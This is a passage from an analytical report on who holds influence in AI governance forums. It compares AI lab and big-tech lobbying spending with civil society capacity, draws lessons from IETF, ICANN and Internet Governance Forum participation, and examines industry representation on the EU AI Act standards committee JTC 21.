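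The example also assumes that each forum requires at least half a staff-year and that any effort beyond that is wasted. If organisations could divide their effort as finely as they liked, and influence depended only on effort, the number of forums would not matter, because the labs would supply 77% of the effort whether there were three forums or 40. With three forums, a lab could assign nearly seven people to each, while each NGO could assign half a person.

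Real forums fall in between. Following one at all takes a minimum amount of work, but a delegate with six colleagues preparing amendments will usually achieve more than a delegate working alone and part-time. Having few forums therefore restrains the labs less than the 20% figure suggests.

Preparation that an organisation does only once puts the NGOs at a disadvantage. Suppose that each organisation must spend half a staff-year acquiring technical knowledge before it can contribute to any forum. An NGO then has one staff-year left, enough for two forums, while a lab can still follow 39. The labs hold 60% of the seats with 12 forums and 83% (195 of 235) with 40. The 83% exceeds their share of the staff because a lab spreads the same initial half staff-year over many more forums.

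### What companies spend

Lobbying registers give some idea of the resources involved. They mostly record efforts to influence lawmakers and officials, so they leave out much of the work in standards committees and industry forums. And because each register covers only one jurisdiction, none of them gives a lab's total policy staff.

In the United States, the large technology companies still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic, but both labs are catching up. The table combines quarterly spending from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) with a count of lobbyists from Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence* (2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen. Anthropic's second-quarter spending is its total for the first half of the year minus its first-quarter spending. The half-year total comes from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut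 penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* article, and the first-quarter figure comes from LegiList, a website that lists lobbying filings.

| Company | US federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Lobbyists who worked on AI issues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | 55 |
| Google | $3.57 million | 45 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | 63 |
| Anthropic | about $1.97 million | 28 or fewer |
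| OpenAI | $1.2 million | 28 or fewer |

The last two entries in the right-hand column are upper limits, because neither lab is among the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists, and the fewest any of those clients had was 28. Scale AI, the data and evaluation supplier that the AI Now Institute criticised for its role in test standards, had 44.

Anthropic reported $360,000 of federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. It spent more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, when its total was $3.13 million. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending over the same six months, to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Lobbyists and policy experts told the *Financial Times* that the AI industry was building a more permanent presence in Washington, which a short grant cannot fund.

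The increase continued from July to September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the American watchdog group POGO. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

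Much of this money has little to do with safety rules. In the second quarter OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, and Meta's lobbyists worked on online child safety and energy infrastructure, among other things. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so a large budget does not show whether a company is lobbying for or against it.

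Tanglis and O'Grady also found that 3,570 people, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues at least once in 2025. Many had several clients, so the study counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for the other 18%. The corporate clients include hospitals and retailers as well as technology companies, and a lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

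As of May 2026, 23 technology companies and associations each declared spending at least €1 million a year on lobbying the EU, for a total of €73 million. Meta declared more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Euronews (2025) reported an earlier analysis of the same register that put the ten largest digital spenders at €49 million, up from €40 million two years before. The industry's lobbying workforce grew from the equivalent of 699 full-time staff in 2023 to 890 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*.

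Companies declare these figures themselves. LobbyControl considers at least 16 of the 189 largest declarations, across all industries, implausibly high, and suspects that other companies declare too little. It also cites a count by the news service Table.media showing that NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' staff fell from 22% under the previous Commission to 16% under the current one. Those meetings covered every subject, not only AI.

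A lab can divide a small amount of lobbying work among several people. OpenAI's entry in the Bundestag's official register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), names six people who lobby the German parliament and government. Their work in 2025 added up to a quarter of one full-time job and cost between €180,001 and €190,000. One of their aims was to persuade Germany to set up an AI safety institute. Meta's Bundestag entry lists costs of at least €1.45 million for the same year.

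A quarter of a full-time job is half the staff time that the worked example allows for a single forum. Half a staff-year may be too much for light contact with one government, or the register may leave out most of the preparation. The six names also suggest that the lab can draw on several specialists for a few days each, whereas an NGO with 1.5 policy staff sends the same person to everything.

No register gives a comparable total for what civil society spends on AI forums, but a rough estimate can assume that one policy employee costs $150,000 a year, including overheads. The twenty NGOs in the example would together spend $4.5 million a year, less than Meta spent on federal lobbying in a single quarter. A lab with 20 policy staff would spend $3 million, close to what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Staff costs and lobbying spending are different measures, since lobbying spending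 can include fees to outside firms, but the comparison suggests that the labs in the example are not unrealistically large.

### What civil society groups report

The broadest evidence on the other side comes from the CIVICUS survey. According to its *Introduction and Methodology*, the alliance received 293 responses from member organisations, interviewed seven experts and held a discussion with eight civil society representatives. The cited interviews took place in November 2025, and CIVICUS published the results in 2026.

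Only 17% of the respondents, about 50 organisations, said they sought to influence the development, deployment or regulation of AI. About a third said they would like to, and nearly half did no such work. The organisations that would like to take part are the most informative about capacity, because they outnumber the active ones by roughly two to one. Some of those doing no such work may have other priorities, and a group that runs a food programme has not necessarily lost anything by staying away from AI policy.

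The 17% figure probably overstates participation in AI safety forums, because it would also include campaigning against a city's facial recognition cameras or working on a national data law. Organisations with an interest in AI may also have been more likely to answer a survey about it. However, the members of a general civil society network are not the specialised digital rights and AI safety groups that forums usually hear from, so the figure is weak evidence of how active those groups are.

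The respondents' main obstacles were a lack of resources, an unfavourable political and regulatory environment, and secrecy about how companies and governments use AI. A Ugandan organisation said that limited funds kept it out of important forums and conferences, and that it lacked the expertise to make its case. An organisation in Jordan mentioned logistics and language, since most international discussion of AI is in English.

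Funding also affects which civil society groups can attend. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, told CIVICUS that India has plenty of money for people who want to work with an AI provider, advise the government on regulation or help build a safety institute. She said this money disappears once someone asks whether the police or welfare offices should use AI at all. This is one person's experience, but if it is common, a forum could include many non-profits but few that raise fundamental objections.

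Other obstacles have little to do with money. One respondent working in Afghanistan said that security concerns and official restrictions ruled out direct advocacy on AI, and other respondents feared that their governments would retaliate if they criticised surveillance. Public grants that pay for participants' flights cannot remove that risk or overturn a visa refusal.

Organisations that did get into a forum describe somewhat different problems. For *Beyond Code*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) interviewed six civil society participants, out of 17 possible candidates, who had worked on the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI treaty or both. The technical nature of the discussions and the dominance of private interests were significant barriers, along with money and logistics. Participants often found it hard to be heard even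 where formal procedures existed.

Ki and colleagues conclude that weak procedures for public participation are as much to blame as civil society's lack of technical expertise. Six interviews are too few to show how much each contributes, and none was with someone from a group that stayed away. Their account still usefully complements the survey, which mostly covers the difficulty of gaining access. They also found that groups with little say in the formal negotiations could influence the agenda without a seat, through advocacy and public pressure, though this takes staff and money.

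## Open membership and actual participation in internet governance

Opening a forum to everyone removes the need for permission, but people still need time, technical knowledge and usually an employer willing to pay for both. Internet governance is a good case for studying how much these requirements limit participation, because some of its main bodies have admitted anyone for decades and kept public records of who took part.

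### How three internet bodies work

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that let computers exchange data, including the one that carries web pages. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a mailing list, comment on a draft or submit one. A working group has to adopt a draft before it can become a standard, and the group then revises the draft until there is "rough consensus". According to an essay on HackCurio, a website about hacker culture, participants prefer humming to voting. Nobody has to use the finished standards, and many are never widely used.

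People take part in the IETF as individuals, even if a company pays them to do it full-time. *Analyzing IETF Data* (Doty, 2021) points out that employers still influence which standards get money and staff. Critics go further and call the arrangement corporate capture.

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. Separate groups represent domain name businesses, other companies, technical experts, non-commercial organisations, individual users and governments. These groups have seats on ICANN's board, although governments have mainly an advisory role. Paid staff, who numbered 386 in April 2020, carry out the policies.

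The Internet Governance Forum is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers and non-profits debate internet policy. It makes no binding decisions.

### Who writes the IETF's standards

For *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) collected 2.4 million emails and 8,711 RFCs, the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards, up to the end of 2020. Their data on RFC authors start in 2001 and cover 4,512 people, with the country known for about 70% and the employer for about 80%.

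| Share of RFC authors | 2001 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 44% |
| Europe | 17% | 40% |
| Asia | 6% | 14% |
| Universities and similar institutions | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| Ten largest affiliations | 25.6% | 35.4% |

The authors came from a wider range of places, but more of them worked for the same few companies. This can happen when a multinational hires engineers in Europe, because its authors then live in more places but still have the same employer. Africa and South America each supplied only about 0.5% of the authors in 2020. That year, the network equipment maker Cisco employed about 12% of all authors, Huawei 7.1% and Google 3.8%.

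The rise from 25.6% to 35.4% may overstate the change. McQuistin and colleagues appear to use the same ten companies for every year, and one of them, Google, had no authors in the data until 2006. The ten largest employers of 2001 would probably have had a higher share that year. Newcomers also still get in, since around 30% of each year's authors are writing their first RFC.

Joining an IETF mailing list is free, but keeping up takes time. In 2020 contributors submitted 7,547 drafts and sent 118,537 emails to 335 lists, an average of about one email a day per list. They also held three plenary meetings and 256 smaller ones. The median RFC published that year had taken 1,170 days from first draft to publication, up from 469 days in 2001. An engineer whose employer sells routers can follow a draft for more than three years as part of the job, but a non-profit with a two-year grant would run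 out of money before the draft was published.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, charges its members a fee. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counts the representatives that 397 organisations sent to its chartered groups, which include the committees that write its standards. Twenty of the organisations supplied half of the representatives. The study suggests the fee favours large organisations and those most interested in influencing the standards. That is plausible, but the IETF charges no membership fee, and its authorship is also concentrated in a few companies.

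Most of the companies in these figures make network equipment, run networks or build browsers, so the data contain almost nothing about large AI labs. Even Google's IETF authors mostly work on how data travels across networks.

### From activity to influence

Counts of authors and emails measure presence. In *The Web We Weave* (2022), Khare, Karan and colleagues came closer to measuring influence by also examining whose drafts succeeded. They used 2.1 million emails, sent by about 45,000 people between 2000 and 2019, to rank participants by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others in the network of email replies.

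The top 10% by this measure sent 43.75% of the emails and wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts in the 2010s. Khare and colleagues also ranked authors by their position in the network of people who write drafts together. Of the 915 highest-ranked authors in 2015–2019, 342 were affiliated with ten organisations.

Many online communities have a small and very active core, so these figures do not prove that the IETF shut anyone out. The core has also become less dominant. Removing the top 5% of participants would have more than halved the largest connected group of correspondents in 2000–2004, but in 2015–2019 it would have taken removing the top 15%. However, joining the core now takes more years of participation than it used to, and people who join it usually stay for at least six or seven years.

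Working groups adopt only about a fifth of drafts. Khare and colleagues used a statistical model of 11,632 drafts to see what successful ones had in common. Drafts did better if they had a very central author or an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper, and worse if they had an author from China Mobile. Huawei is one of the largest employers of authors but is not among the companies with a statistically significant effect. A company can evidently send many people to a forum without gaining a clear advantage for its proposals.

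The model was not very accurate. Given one adopted draft and one unadopted draft, a version that used only the authors' standing in the email network ranked the adopted one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding all the other data, including the text of the emails, raised the figure to 74%. Central authors may also do better because they have more experience or know what a working group already wants. And adoption comes early in the process, so it does not show who changed the text afterwards.

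Email counts can also be misleading. *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026), from the research project Sodestream, compares the IETF and the W3C between 2004 and 2023. People who took part in both sent around 20% of the W3C's messages but wrote only around 5% of its documents.

Holding office gives a person more direct power, since the chair of an IETF working group judges whether the group has reached consensus. In the year before they first became chairs, 87.5% of chairs were already in the top fifth of the email network. Area directors rank above the chairs. They each oversee many working groups and make up less than 1% of active participants, according to *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023).

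Recruiting more candidates does not always change who gets leadership posts. Motherboard's *Memo Decries American White Male Culture at Internet Engineering Task Force* describes an experiment in which participants put forward unusually many women for these posts, and the IETF selected none of them. One IETF participant called this a clear case of systemic bias. Another thought bias might explain some of the decisions, but not all.

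### Working culture at the IETF

Email archives can't show who read a mailing list and decided not to post, or why. Cath-Speth (2021), in *Changing Minds and Machines*, looked for such reasons during three years of fieldwork at the IETF, including 65 interviews. She studied a group of human rights advocates who wanted engineers to consider privacy and free expression when designing protocols, so her findings are strongest on how the IETF treats such advocates.

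Arguments at the IETF are blunt, and veterans told newcomers not to take them personally. In one case, advocates warned that a draft on checking the identity of people who register domain names could help governments censor websites. An engineer urged the working group to ignore their comments, calling them "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction". Several advocates told Cath-Speth that exchanges like this discouraged them.

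Many engineers think that harsh criticism produces better protocols. Some also see it as a way to limit how many people they have to deal with. "We don't have the resources to engage with the entire planet," one senior engineer told Cath-Speth. Every new participant does add to the discussion that others must read. But a hostile atmosphere selects people who are comfortable arguing in English with strangers, and they aren't necessarily the best engineers. Cath-Speth found that it discouraged women and people from the Global South in particular.

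Much of the work at meetings happens in corridors and bars. People who want to start a new project often buy drinks for those whose opinions they need. One interviewee explained that engineers from rival network operators get to know each other this way and later help one another in emergencies, even when their bosses would object. These friendships benefit everyone who relies on the internet, but they are harder to form for someone who feels out of place or unsafe in a room with hundreds of men and a handful of women.

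Cath-Speth also found that participants' employers mattered a great deal, although everyone formally speaks as an individual. Engineers from companies that carry a lot of internet traffic or make popular browsers often settled heated arguments. One interviewee thought this reasonable. If someone from Google reports that the company already uses a new protocol for all its video, other engineers learn something that no human rights group could have told them. Part of a large company's advantage may therefore come from the systems it runs, and the company would keep that part even if it sent only one person.

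### ICANN and its regular participants

ICANN has tried for years to attract women, younger people and participants from poorer regions. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, interviewed 467 people who had attended at least three of ICANN's nine main meetings between October 2015 and June 2018. They spoke to all 30 board members, 132 staff and 305 people from the groups that represent business, users and others. They chose those 305 at random, and the group's make-up largely matches ICANN's published attendance statistics.

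About two thirds of the interviewees were men, and about two thirds came from the Global North. A quarter (120) were white men over 40 from the Global North with advanced English. Only five were women of colour aged 40 or under from the Global South with moderate English or less. The separate shares for gender and region are more informative than this contrast, which is partly due to how few people belong to five minorities at once.

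Jongen and Scholte asked interviewees how unequal influence was within ICANN, on a scale where 0 means no inequality and 3 the greatest.

| Influence depends on | Average score |
|---|---|
| English skills | 2.21 |
| Region | 2.18 |
| Ethnicity or race | 1.36 |
| Age | 1.28 |
| Gender | 1.13 |

These scores record perceptions, and women gave gender a higher average score (1.41) than men did (0.99). Jongen and Scholte did not count who spoke at meetings or who held office, but their interviews suggest how language might affect both. Several people said that weaker English speakers hesitated to take the microphone, and others felt that limited English reduced their chances of leading a working group. Attendance figures would still include delegates held back in these ways.

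Of these perceived inequalities, only inequality between regions was significantly related to people's confidence in ICANN. The interviewees generally cared more about other things, such as whether ICANN was accountable and solved problems. Jongen and Scholte conclude that insiders are unlikely to insist on greater equality, even if they favour it in principle. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who could not afford to come, or who came once or twice and gave up.

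Confidence in ICANN is lower among people less involved in it. In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) also surveyed 62 people who work on internet governance but not within ICANN. On a scale from 0 to 4, average confidence in ICANN was 3.00 among board members, 3.11 among staff, 2.45 among other participants and 2.18 among the outsiders. In a separate survey of 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations, nearly half gave no opinion of ICANN, and many of them had probably never heard of it.

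The two surveys give opposite impressions of confidence in ICANN in the Global South. Among ICANN participants, those from sub-Saharan Africa had slightly more confidence in it (2.72) than North Americans did (2.51). Among leaders outside ICANN, South Africans had less confidence (an average of 1.29 on a scale from 0 to 3) than Americans did (1.93). ICANN's efforts to win over participants from poorer regions may have worked on those it reached, or perhaps only people who already liked ICANN kept attending. Either way, a forum that surveys its own regulars will probably overestimate how well it serves a region.

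*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes the common argument for open forums that broad participation gave internet standards their legitimacy, and it recommends broad participation for AI too. But the ICANN insiders had more confidence in the IETF (3.14) than in any other body they rated, even though ten companies employ about a third of its authors. They may value the IETF for its open rules or its working protocols, so their confidence does not show that participation is broad.

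### The Internet Governance Forum

Attendance figures for the Internet Governance Forum are hard to interpret. The Forum meets in a different country each year, and people who live nearby can attend more easily, so a region's share of attendees partly reflects the choice of host. Shares by sector are also ambiguous. Because the Forum makes no rules, a company with little interest in its debates loses nothing by staying away. A high share of attendees from civil society could therefore mean that the Forum is welcoming or that it has little power.

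Jongen and Scholte's figures at least show who values the Forum. ICANN insiders rated their confidence in it at 2.02 out of 4, well below their rating of the IETF. The 62 outsiders gave it 2.52, more than they gave ICANN, but Jongen and Scholte had recruited them from the Forum's regular participants. Both groups had the most confidence in the IETF, but between ICANN and the Forum, each preferred the one it attended.

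### What small groups have achieved

In 2014 two human rights advocates proposed that the IETF's research arm study how protocols affect human rights. Cath's *The Technology We Choose to Create* describes how a lawyer from Brazil, a technologist at a British free expression organisation and an experienced American engineer then set up a research group. Around 75 people contributed actively over three years, about a third of them from industry, and some meetings drew as many as 120. Cath (also known as Cath-Speth) was herself one of the two writers of the group's main document.

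In October 2017 the group published RFC 8280 in the technical body's official series, with guidance on how engineers could take human rights into account. Three people had put a new subject on the agenda of a large organization. But the document was research, not a standard, and few engineers used it. Cath attributes this mainly to engineers' belief that they should not prescribe how people use their protocols. There is little sign that the document changed any protocol, so counting authors and documents could overstate civil society's success.

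Non-profits have had more effect when they objected to one particular decision. In 2001 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a small American non-profit, raised concerns at the IETF about a plan for services that alter web content on its way to the reader. The IETF's architecture board then advised that any such service should require authorisation from the sender or the recipient. Some engineers also disliked the plan, so the non-profit was not solely responsible for this outcome.

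The other example comes from ICANN. In 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell a private equity firm the registry that runs .org addresses, which many charities use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other non-profits campaigned against the sale, and in April 2020 ICANN's board refused to approve it. The attorney general of California, where ICANN is incorporated, had also written to the board urging it to refuse, and his letter may have mattered as much as the campaign.

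In both cases a small number of people could stop or restrict the plan, and the objectors knew who those people were. The human rights group wanted hundreds of engineers in dozens of working groups to change their habits, and no single body could order them to do so. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a non-profit with few staff should look for a specific decision to contest.

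### What carries over to AI

The general pattern probably carries over from internet governance to AI safety. Following a forum for years is expensive in both fields, and companies that sell products in the field have the most reason to pay. The exact shares do not carry over, because AI forums have different members and rules.

Researchers could measure how concentrated participation is at the IETF only because it publishes its emails, drafts and lists of authors. These records also let someone who could not afford to attend a meeting read what happened and object by email. Many AI forums publish little beyond a final text, so an equally small group could dominate one without outsiders being able to tell. A lack of comparable figures for an AI forum is therefore no reason to assume its participation is broader than the IETF's.

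The IETF's unofficial motto is "We believe in rough consensus and running code". A small team can win an argument by building something and showing that it works, but the emphasis on running code also favours companies that can deploy a protocol to millions of users. Protocols for AI agents are similar, since anyone can write software that uses them but companies with many users can deploy it more widely.

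Even so, the main body for such protocols is less open than the IETF. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares the IETF with the Agentic AI Foundation, which is responsible for Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. A few industry representatives make the foundation's main decisions, and the wider community has little chance to take part at that level. An engineer from a small firm can write code for the protocol but has little say in who decides its future. The foundation's rules give companies an advantage that they had to gain within open rules at the IETF.

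Internet standards are voluntary, which also limits the harm a narrow group of authors can do, because companies can ignore a bad protocol. Cath (2026), in *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, argues that her findings about exclusion matter more as the EU relies on standards bodies to achieve the aims of its laws. A firm can't as easily ignore a standard tied to the AI Act, because it would then have to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

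Anyone with a computer can read an internet protocol, implement it and test whether an objection is correct. But an AI safety forum may be discussing a model that only one company can examine. If the company says that a proposed test would be impractical, or that its model lacks a dangerous ability, other participants may be unable to check. Openly available models help somewhat, but not if the dispute is about an ability those models lack.

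Large companies at the IETF benefit from knowing how a protocol performs on their own networks, but rivals can often run their own trials, and anyone can study the published design. An AI lab that withholds its model has a stronger advantage. An open mailing list or a free seat for a non-profit would not remove that advantage, because the non-profit would also need access to the model or test results from someone independent of the lab.

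## Standards committees: who attends, who drafts and who votes

JTC 21, the committee that drafts European standards for the AI Act, is much less open than the IETF. Two counts of its members differ on whether most represent industry.

### How a standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that it asks a recognised standards organisation to write a standard, checks the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply (the "presumption of conformity") only after this citation.

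The AI Act leaves many important details to these standards. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, workplaces or courts, must reduce the remaining risks to an "acceptable" level, which the Act does not define. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft standard on risk management sets out methods for judging whether a company has reached that level. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces the newsletter with a group inside JTC 21 that tries to widen participation. Companies will assess most high-risk systems themselves, so where the standard is vague, the seller will usually be the first to interpret it.

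Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said a company could complete every step a standard prescribes for finding bias in its data and still sell a system that causes harm. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, agreed that standards tend to describe a process, which makes it harder to enforce a result.

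Some critics accept part of the case for using standards. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told the Observatory that laws would be even more complex if they had to settle every technical detail. But she objects to letting private organisations decide questions of fundamental rights.

### From a national committee to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. They set up JTC 21, their joint technical committee on AI, in June 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, and it revised the request in 2025.

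Experts normally join through a national standards body. Each body runs a "mirror committee", which follows the European work and decides how the country will vote. The body also decides who can join this committee. ETUC (2023) examined the rules of 34 national bodies and found that the conditions for trade unions differed between countries.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | Asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular parts of the Act |
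| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | Write the text and look for consensus |
| Early check | Commission | Reviews the draft before the public sees it |
| Public enquiry | Anyone may comment; national bodies vote | Propose changes, and approve or reject the draft |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Adopt or reject the final text |
| Assessment | Commission | Cites the standard in the Official Journal, or refuses |
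| Objection | EU governments or the European Parliament | Ask the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation |

In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country, so a consumer group's expert can argue directly with one from Microsoft. But only national bodies can vote on the finished draft. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers have a right to take part and receive EU grants, but they cannot vote.

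National bodies can vote a draft down. To pass, a draft needs the support of enough national bodies, and those bodies must represent enough of the population. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed both tests when its public enquiry closed in January 2026, and it drew 1,288 comments. The vote and comment totals do not show whether the opposition came from companies that found the draft too strict or from people who found it too weak.

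According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip the final formal vote if it received enough support at the enquiry stage. Skipping the vote saves time but removes one of the points at which a national committee could change its position.

The Commission does not write the standards but can refuse them. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers, who attend meetings and explain what the Act requires. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. If a final standard is inadequate, the Commission can replace it with its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so but said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

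### Two counts of JTC 21's members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added some whom others had described as members and a few named on pages such as speakers' profiles. The committee's own inclusiveness group later sent members a questionnaire, which the Commission cited in its reply to the Ombudsman.

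| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched in March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 | 146 of the 195 eligible |
| Main result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

The Observatory's method misses anyone who doesn't mention the work online, and the Observatory could not confirm every membership that people claimed. The method may also overcount consultants, although the Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias between groups. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a commercial reason to advertise that they help write its standards, while civil servants have little to gain from doing so.

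The questionnaire's results depend on who answered and how they described themselves, and ETUC acknowledges that it cannot guarantee the sample is representative. If just over half of the 146 respondents came from outside industry, they numbered at least 74, or 38% of all 195 people. If the 49 people who did not answer all worked for companies, industry would have had a majority of about 62%.

The two counts may also differ because they classify consultants differently. The Observatory counted 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% of its sample. Company employees alone make up 38%. A consultant filling in a questionnaire could reasonably tick "independent", even if a technology company pays for the work. The Commission does not explain how the questionnaire handled such cases. If it treated many consultants as independent, both counts could be consistent with much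 the same committee membership.

The two results are also closer on civil society than they appear. The Commission gives one combined figure for four groups, and a ministry official or a professor does not necessarily represent consumers or workers. The Commission's statement would still be true if civil society made up a tenth of the committee.

The Commission has described the balance both ways. In January 2025 it told the Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a natural feature of highly technical work. It added that civil society clearly had more experts on this committee than on committees for other safety laws. In February 2026 it cited the questionnaire in its reply to the Ombudsman, but noted that it held no official statistics.

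National committees may be a better place to look for influence over the vote. The Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands. Civil society accounted for about 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British ones. These figures come from official membership lists, so they are more reliable than a LinkedIn search, but the few national bodies that publish such lists may not be typical of the rest.

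Membership lists don't show who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory anonymously that about twenty people kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. If that is typical, a company with two or three diligent experts could have more influence than its share of the membership suggests.

### How one company can be present several times

The one-seat rule in the worked example does not apply at JTC 21, because a company with offices in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each. "If I am Google, I am sending people in multiple countries," Shrishak told the Observatory. The membership fees are not much of an obstacle for a multinational.

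The Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It found only one representative for most European companies. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that experts from different countries defended each other's comments when they worked for the same company. An anonymous expert went further and claimed to have seen people from seven countries express very similar opinions, before realising that they all had the same line manager. Dornier's account, given under her own name, supports the general claim that colleagues from different countries back each other, but it does not confirm that seven countries were involved in this case.

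Consultants make it harder to trace who is represented on the committee. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on it, but participants are identified in meetings only by name and country. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. Unnamed sources told the Observatory that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. Outsiders cannot confirm this or rule it out without a list of the consultants' clients.

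Employees of some companies also hold posts in the national committees. The Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. In February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary at the company's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, so they cannot simply vote as their employer would like. They still have some discretion in how they present it. One anonymous expert said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

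Organisations other than multinationals also hold important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer organisation ANEC co-chairs that group and has experts in every working group. Small businesses may side with large ones when a requirement is expensive, so a leader from that sector may not always be an ally for consumer groups.

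An organisation that arrives with a draft also has an advantage. Shrishak said that drafting often begins with a blank page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy on risk can submit it, and the debate then starts from their wording. A standard close to that policy also costs them less to follow. A non-profit could do the same, but it is less likely to have a text ready.

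The workload favours full-time participants. ETUC's newsletter lists at least 16 days of JTC 21 meetings between early January and mid-March 2026, including a three-day workshop in Delft and a five-day meeting in London, although people could join both online. Few organisations would need to attend everything. Giorgi said that gathering trade unions' comments and taking an active part in meetings was a full-time job. The worked example allowed half that time, or half a staff-year, for each forum. An anonymous participant from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

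Civil society experts who do get this far can affect the text. Those who spoke to the Observatory said they were active in the working groups and had improved the protection of fundamental rights. Dornier was more cautious, saying the effect of wider participation would become clear only after the votes.

### The link to the global committee

JTC 21 does much of its work alongside SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48. JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Under agreements with ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards where these meet European needs. In late 2024, more than a third of JTC 21's planned standards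 closely resembled SC 42 texts.

Company employees hold many of the senior posts at SC 42. When the Observatory published its report, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The leaders of these groups judge whether there is consensus. The Observatory also looked at seven ISO/IEC standards that were linked to JTC 21's work and had a named editor. Six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM.

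Evidence on the rest of SC 42's members is much more limited. The Observatory relies on sources who said that almost everyone there came from Big Tech. It also cites a 2004 study of ISO, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants in ISO's work and NGOs 3%. That study is more than a decade older than SC 42, so it is weak evidence about the present committee.

A company with people on both the European committee, JTC 21, and the global one, SC 42, can argue for a text twice. This is fairly easy in Luxembourg, where a single national committee with 28 delegates follows both. But the four organisations with a right to take part in European standards work are not automatically admitted at the global level, and Dornier said that even if they were, they would need twice the resources. Several interviewees described experts at JTC 21 saying they would settle a question at SC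 42, which left out anyone who could attend only the European meeting.

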